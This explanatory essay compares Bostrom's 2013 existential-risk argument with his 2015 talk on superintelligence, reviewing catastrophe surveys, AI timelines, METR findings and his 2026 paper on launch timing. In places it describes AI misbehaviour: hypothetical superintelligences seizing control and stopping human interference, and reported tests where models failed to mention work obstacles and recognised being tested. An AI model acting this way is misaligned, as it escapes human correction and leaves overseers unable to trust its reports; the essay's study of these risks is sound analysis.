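Under maxipok, whether to build such a system depends on how likely a black ball is and how likely the system is to end in permanent tyranny. Bostrom estimates neither probability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which surveyed experts, skilled forecasters and the public in May and June 2026, offers some evidence about the political risk. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert saw a roughly 25 per cent chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040. Forecasters who expected more such reversals argued that AI strengthens surveillance and censorship.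 Two countries becoming authoritarian would be far from a permanent world tyranny, but the forecast suggests that authoritarian rulers could easily gain control of the system Bostrom proposes.

### How likely is a catastrophe?

In the companion paper, Bostrom writes that estimates of 10 to 20 per cent for total existential risk this century are fairly typical among people who have examined the issue, though he admits that they are heavily subjective. In a note, he supports them with figures of 19 per cent from a poll and 9.5 per cent from a British government review.

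The poll took place at a conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford in July 2008. The organisers asked participants for their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100, and the median for human extinction was 19 per cent (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008, *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*). The report does not give the number of respondents, and it leaves out blank answers even though some may have meant zero. Sandberg and Bostrom advise taking the results "with a grain of salt". People who attend a conference on catastrophes are also likely to worry about them more than most.

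The other figure comes from the Stern Review on the economics of climate change (2006), which assumed a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction each year, or 9.5 per cent over a century (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰). The review used this rate to decide how much to discount benefits in the distant future. A forum post, *Current Estimates for Likelihood of X-Risk?*, describes the figure as an upper bound for modelling, so it adds little to the evidence.

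A more careful attempt followed in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They discussed their forecasts in teams over four months. According to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert gave a 6 per cent chance of human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster 1 per cent. For a catastrophe, defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the median expert gave 20 per cent and the median superforecaster 9 per cent.

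In a post written with the institute, Hadshar compares the superforecasters' answers with estimates that Toby Ord published in 2020. The table also includes the 2008 medians.

| Cause | 2008 poll | Ord | Superforecasters, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 5% | 10% | 0.38% |
| Engineered pandemic | 2% | 3.3% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 1% | 0.1% | 0.074% |
| Natural pandemic | 0.05% | 0.01% | 0.0018% |
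| All causes | 19% | 17% | 1% |

Ord's figures are for existential catastrophe by 2120, which is broader than extinction, while the tournament's definition of extinction included any fall in the population below 5,000. Tournament participants gave their pandemic figures in a separate survey, without team discussion.

All three columns support Bostrom's claim that natural hazards are a small part of the total risk. The superforecasters put extinction from all non-anthropogenic causes at 0.0043 per cent, less than a hundredth of their overall figure, though they disagree with him about the size of the total. Nanotechnology has become less prominent as a danger. The 2008 respondents put the risk from nanotech weapons at 5 per cent, the same as for AI, whereas the 2022 tournament concentrated on nuclear weapons, biology and AI.

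Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that after months of discussion neither group had materially changed the other's mind, despite incentives to share their best arguments. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 soon, so the organisers rewarded participants for predicting what others would say. Those who did this well tended to give lower estimates of risk. Their success may be a sign of good judgement, but the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, many of whom already knew one another's views.

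### Surveys about AI

Most of the newer surveys are about AI alone. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. One question asked how likely it was that future progress in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no deadline. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (2026) reports that the 1,321 people who answered gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high numbers. Before the Harvard event began, its audience answered an adapted version of the question and gave a mean of 50.5 per cent, probably in large part because people already worried about AI chose to attend.

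AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that three of four question wordings produced a median of 5 per cent and the fourth produced 10, so the result does not depend on a single phrase. But Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American for *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of the questions took the perspective of people who already believed in the danger. He was one of about 20,000 researchers invited, and he declined. Roughly one in seven took part, so the answers may not represent the field.

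In the 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts estimated the risk of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance of an AI-related one by 2100 at 2 per cent if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and 10 per cent if it is rapid. "Rapid" means that AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. With rapid progress, the figure for a catastrophe from any cause was 15 per cent. The summary does not give the number of respondents, but an earlier survey of the same panel, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), had 277 experts. AI specialists in the 2022 tournament put the risk from AI at 12 per cent, using the same threshold, so these forecasts show no clear rise, although the two groups were different.

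Other recent results sound more alarming because they use a lower threshold for catastrophe. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri and co-authors, 2026), 272 experts rated 24 AI risks over three rounds in late 2025. According to a forum summary, *New paper prioritizing risks from AI*, they gave 18 of the 24 a more than 10 per cent chance of a "catastrophic" outcome within five years. But a financial loss of over $100 billion or a million deaths was enough to qualify, and humanity could recover from either.

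In November 2026, researchers asked 241 language models from 33 developers the 2023 question. The resulting paper is titled *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). The models' answer is not independent evidence of the danger, because language models learn from what people write, including about AI risk.

These surveys show that Bostrom's 10 to 20 per cent is at the high end of estimates for extinction from all causes, and that well-informed people still differ by a factor of six or more. None of them can measure the risk the way a count of past impacts measures the risk from asteroids.

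### Counting the papers

Bostrom supports his complaint that academics neglect human extinction with a bar chart in the companion paper. In August 2012 he searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, for "dung beetle", "snowboarding", "zinc oxalate" and "human extinction". The chart shows far fewer papers for "human extinction" than for any of the other terms. Its scale runs to 1,200 papers, but it doesn't give exact counts.

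A forum post, *Are there more papers on dung beetles than human extinction*, repeated the exercise with Google Scholar in February 2019. For the period since 2018, it found 1,830 results for dung beetles and 449 for "human extinction". Adding "existential risk" and "global catastrophic risk" raised the extinction count to 940. A search that used a longer list of terms and excluded citations found more results for extinction than for dung beetles, but many of those papers were about something else.

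Counting papers is a poor way to measure neglect. A virologist who studies pandemics or an astronomer who tracks asteroids may never write "human extinction", and governments spend money on such dangers without publishing papers. Bostrom acknowledges in a note that a great deal of academic work bears on individual existential risks. The chart does show that few researchers were studying extinction as a subject in its own right.

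His better argument that extinction risk is neglected is economic. Safety from extinction benefits everyone whether or not they pay for it, so even a large country that invests in it receives only a small part of the benefit. Most of the people who would benefit have not been born, so they cannot contribute. He also expected any new money to go to smaller risks that are easier to study within established disciplines.

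The literature has grown a lot since 2012. Jehn and colleagues searched the OpenAlex database in July 2024 for "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk" and found 3,437 documents. The yearly number rose from about 10 in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023, and the topics now include climate change, pandemics and food security as well as AI. Some of the documents mention the terms only in passing or use "existential risk" in another sense, but a separate, hand-checked collection shows the same trend. Part of the growth may come from wider use of the terms themselves, since "global catastrophic risk" only came into general use around 2008. The field is still small, most of the research comes from the United States and Britain, and a small group of authors wrote many of the articles.

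## The 2015 TED talk on superintelligence compared

Two years after the Oxford talk, Bostrom gave another about just one of the dangers on his list, superintelligence, which is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every domain. In *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, which TED posted on 27 April 2015, he says it may arrive this century, and he wants people to work out how to make it safe before anyone builds it.

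### From apes to superintelligence

Bostrom starts by describing how unusual the present is. If the Earth had formed a year ago, he says, humans would be ten minutes old and the industrial era would have begun two seconds ago. Technology is the immediate cause of today's productivity, but he thinks the ultimate cause is the human brain. He compares Kanzi, an ape who learned 200 symbols, with the physicist Edward Witten. Only 250,000 generations have passed since their last common ancestor, and complicated mechanisms take a long time to evolve, so he argues that the differences between their brains must be fairly minor. Yet those differences took us from using broken-off branches to building intercontinental missiles. He infers that another change in what does the thinking could have enormous consequences.

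The comparison shows that a small change can have huge effects, but not that those effects come quickly. People had modern brains for a very long time before they built missiles, which required knowledge accumulated by earlier generations. A machine, however, could start with that knowledge.

Bostrom then compares the physical limits of brains and computers. A neuron fires perhaps 200 times a second, while a transistor switches billions of times. Signals travel along nerve fibres at 100 metres a second at most, but in computers they can approach the speed of light, three million times faster. A brain also has to fit inside a skull, whereas a computer can fill a warehouse. Machines could therefore eventually far surpass brains, but we can infer little from these figures about how hard that is to achieve. Transistors were already this fast in 2015, when Bostrom described AI as "nowhere near"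 a human's ability to learn and plan across different domains.

He also expects AI to pass through the human range quickly. On a scale of intelligence that starts at zero, he places the "village idiot" close to Witten or Einstein, whereas most people picture them at opposite ends. It might take many years of hard work to match a mouse, many more to match a chimpanzee and more again to match the village idiot, but AI would overtake Witten "a few moments later". Machines would then be better and much faster at inventing than people. Cures for ageing, space colonisation and the uploading of minds into computers might soon follow.

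### Goals and the control problem

The fate of chimpanzees depends more on what humans do than on what chimpanzees do. Bostrom thinks humanity's fate could depend on a superintelligence in the same way, so its goals would matter a great deal. He treats intelligence as an optimisation process that steers the future towards a particular set of outcomes. Such a process can be very good at this without having a goal that people would find worthwhile.

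Suppose an AI's goal is to make humans smile. A weak AI does useful or amusing things. A superintelligent one takes control of the world and puts electrodes in people's facial muscles, because that is more effective. If the goal is to solve a difficult mathematical problem, the best method might be to turn the planet into a giant computer and stop people from interfering. The second example illustrates what philosophers call instrumental convergence, in which agents with very different final goals may have reason to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as gaining resources.

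Bostrom calls these "cartoon examples" and doesn't expect things to go wrong in exactly these ways. He uses them to argue that anyone who builds a powerful optimiser needs to make sure its objective includes everything they care about. He illustrates this with the myth of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and then his food and his daughter did.

Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, is sceptical of this kind of reasoning. He says that people who don't build AI systems every day misjudge how easily "clean-sounding stories" turn out to be wrong. The mathematician Olle Häggström replies in *Full speed ahead!* that Amodei should give readers a concrete reason to think the predictions will fail in ways that are good for humanity. Bostrom's examples assume a system that pursues one objective without limit, and he gives no evidence in the talk that machine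 learning will produce one. His more modest claim, that high intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals, doesn't depend on that assumption.

Bostrom doubts that people could simply switch off a superintelligence, and he thinks they should not rely on containing it. They would instead have to solve the control problem, which is how to ensure that it does what its makers would want. He calls writing out everything people value in computer code "beyond hopeless". He proposes building an AI that uses its own intelligence to learn what people value, and that is motivated to pursue those values or to do what it predicts people would approve of.

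Building a safe superintelligence is harder than building just any superintelligence, so someone might build one without knowing how to make it safe. Bostrom therefore wants the safety problem solved in advance, though he accepts that some parts may have to wait until engineers know how the system will work.

### The two talks side by side

The 2013 column describes the companion paper.

| | 2013 | 2015 |
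|---|---|---|
| Question | What should people who care about humanity's future put first? | What happens when machines become more intelligent than people? |
| Scope of risk | Anything that could end humanity or ruin its potential | Superintelligence with badly chosen goals |
| Role of technological maturity | A condition for humanity to reach safely | Something superintelligence could bring about quickly |
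| Moral premise | Possible future lives count as much as present ones | AI should share "our values" |
| Evidence | Survival of past natural hazards; subjective estimates of total risk | Evolution, the physics of computing, and a survey about dates |
| Remedy | Reduce existential risk of every kind, starting with research | Solve the control problem in advance |
| Tone | Academic and cautious | Full of jokes, and "fairly optimistic" about a solution |

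Both talks discuss technological maturity. In the 2013 talk, humanity would reach it after a long period with many risks, one of which is superintelligence. In the 2015 talk, superintelligence would bring about technological maturity, perhaps very quickly, so its goals would largely determine whether humanity keeps its potential. The later talk makes most of the earlier argument about superintelligence alone. It still mentions nanotechnology, but as something a superintelligence might invent.

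Bostrom leaves the astronomical numbers out of the 2015 talk. He looks to the far future only at the end, when he imagines people a million years from now deciding that getting superintelligence right was the one thing our century did that really mattered. The argument hardly needs the numbers, because a superintelligence that killed everyone alive would be a disaster on almost any moral view. In 2013 he also counted stagnation, such as permanently giving up new technology, as an existential catastrophe, but in 2015 he doesn't discuss what would be lost if nobody ever built superintelligence.

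The narrower argument is easier to follow but depends more heavily on the case that AI is dangerous. Someone who heard the 2013 talk and doubted the danger from AI could still worry about engineered viruses. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that many people who give priority to the long-term future also consider AI the leading existential risk this century. Poverty, global health and climate change become more attractive causes by comparison if the arguments about AI are weak.

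### When human-level AI might arrive

In the talk, Bostrom cites a survey of AI experts that he had helped to run a couple of years earlier. Respondents gave the year by which they thought there would be a 50 per cent chance of human-level machine intelligence, assuming that nothing seriously disrupted science. Bostrom gives the median answer as 2040 or 2050, depending on the group of experts, but also says that "nobody really knows". The survey report, *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (posted online in 2025), gives a median of 2040 for all respondents. The mean was 2081, because a few people chose very distant dates and nobody could choose one in the past.

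The wording of such questions strongly affects the answers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews later surveys. The median date for a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 a year later. For the full automation of labour, however, the 2023 median was 2116. Since a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, much of that 69-year gap probably comes from the wording.

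The most recent figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports a survey run in April and May 2026. The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that does at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must outperform nine out of ten professionals and cost at most five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050, which implies roughly a 40 per cent chance by then. Superforecasters also gave an 80 per cent chance, with a median date of 2047.

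These dates are no earlier than the ones Bostrom cited in 2015, although AI has improved greatly since then. This doesn't show that experts haven't changed their minds, because the definitions differ. The newer definition leaves out physical work but requires much better than typical performance.

There is also evidence that recent forecasts have underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

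METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that time horizons on mostly software-related tasks now double about every 3.6 months. Time horizons were about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with answers that a computer can check.

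Models do less well where success depends on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that developers train models by rewarding correct answers, which is easier in mathematics and programming than in choosing a research direction.

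AI's breadth can no longer fairly be described as "nowhere near" a human's, but progress has not followed Bostrom's line from mouse to chimpanzee to human. The same model can be better than skilled people at programming and worse than them at judging an argument, so there is no single moment when AI reaches human level.

### Signs of an intelligence explosion

Bostrom expected progress to speed up sharply once machines became better inventors than people. Some speed-up may have come before that point. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is accelerating the company's own research. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the nonprofit concluded that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a plausible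 range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to the research probably accounts for most of the difference, and METR found no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Doubling the speed of research is also a much smaller change than overtaking Witten in a few moments. An explosion would require a sustained series of improvements, each bringing the next one sooner.

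### Learning human values in practice

Developers have taken up part of Bostrom's proposal. Anthropic uses a written constitution to train its Claude models, and published a new version, *Claude's new constitution*, in January 2026. It replaces a list of separate principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, though it keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases. This approach relies on the model's intelligence to apply general reasons to new situations, much as Bostrom suggested. But Anthropic wrote down which values the model should have, rather than leaving it to work out humanity's values for itself.

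The constitution also asks Claude to put safety, which mainly means not undermining human oversight, before its other aims. Anthropic's reason is that current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. In 2015 Bostrom hoped for an AI that would be safe even without human control because it shared our values. Anthropic keeps human control because it can't yet be sure that training has produced those values.

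In the talk, Bostrom warns that an AI's values must match ours in every new situation, as well as in familiar ones that people can easily check. Published tests show how hard that is to establish. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than their predecessor, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles to their work, such as a missing file. The accompanying safety report says GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing that it was being tested. If a model can tell when it is being tested, its good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

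### Bostrom's later position

On his website, Bostrom now writes that superintelligence is "presumably not very far off". He thinks humanity wasted most of the years since his 2014 book "on the couch munching potato chips". In his working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he nevertheless finds that people now alive would often do best with only a short delay.

In the paper, Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will eventually die unless medicine improves dramatically. His simplest model assumes that people have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence goes well, their annual risk of death stays at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent, which gives a life expectancy of 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone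 dies at once. If the probability of that is *x*, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which means when *x* is below 97 per cent. This threshold depends heavily on the cure for ageing, and would be 33 per cent if superintelligence added only 20 years.

That compares launching now with never launching. Waiting allows time for safety research, but people die in the meantime. Bostrom's formula for the best delay is

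*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

where *p* is the risk of catastrophe today, *r* is the continuous rate at which safety work reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once. For a starting risk of 50 per cent, the formula gives:

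| Yearly fall in risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

The longest delays occur when safety improves at a moderate rate. If it improves very slowly, waiting loses more than it gains, and if it improves very fast, the work is soon done.

In 2003 Bostrom calculated that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. The 2026 paper differs mostly because it takes a person-affecting view, which gives no weight to future generations. Among existing people, the old and the sick can't wait long and the very poor have less to lose, so they have reason to prefer an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable.

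Bostrom also expects safety work to be especially productive once a system capable of AGI exists, because researchers can then test that system and use it to help them. He therefore advises "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning fast progress towards AGI and then a pause of months or a few years before full deployment. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) sets out a similar trade-off mathematically. A late pause is better if stronger models make safety research more productive, and if what researchers learn from weaker models soon goes out of date. But a late pause does not protect against dangers that arise before it.

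A late pause may also be hard to arrange. Bostrom is most comfortable with a leading developer pausing for as long as its lead over competitors lasts, but he notes that such leads are now only a few months. He worries that a government ban could drive the work to less careful countries, or require a system of enforcement that became totalitarian. A temporary pause might also turn into a permanent ban, so permanent stagnation, which he left out in 2015, is again among the dangers. He says the paper doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

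Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a recent survey would slow or stop development of the most advanced AI. Häggström, who had praised Bostrom's 2014 book, finds Bostrom's new paper reckless. He thinks most people would reject even a 1 per cent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000, and that many care about future generations, whom its calculation leaves out. He would want a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone built superintelligence, and complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. Bostrom says he is leaving the impersonal view for later work, but Häggström answers that Bostrom is responsible for what he chooses to publish first.

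Another problem with the 97 per cent figure is that it measures only average life expectancy. Bostrom notes that the risk could also be read as the expected share of humanity that dies. On that reading, a launch certain to kill 96 per cent of people would be acceptable under the model if the rest lived for 1,400 years.

In replies to readers, Bostrom has denied that the model shows that such a risk is acceptable. Some models later in the paper give less weight to extra years in an already long life, which makes launching early less attractive. He has also said that he would not defend the person-affecting view as correct, and that it may be one part of a more complex morality. He has not yet said how much weight it should have against the future generations central to his 2013 argument.
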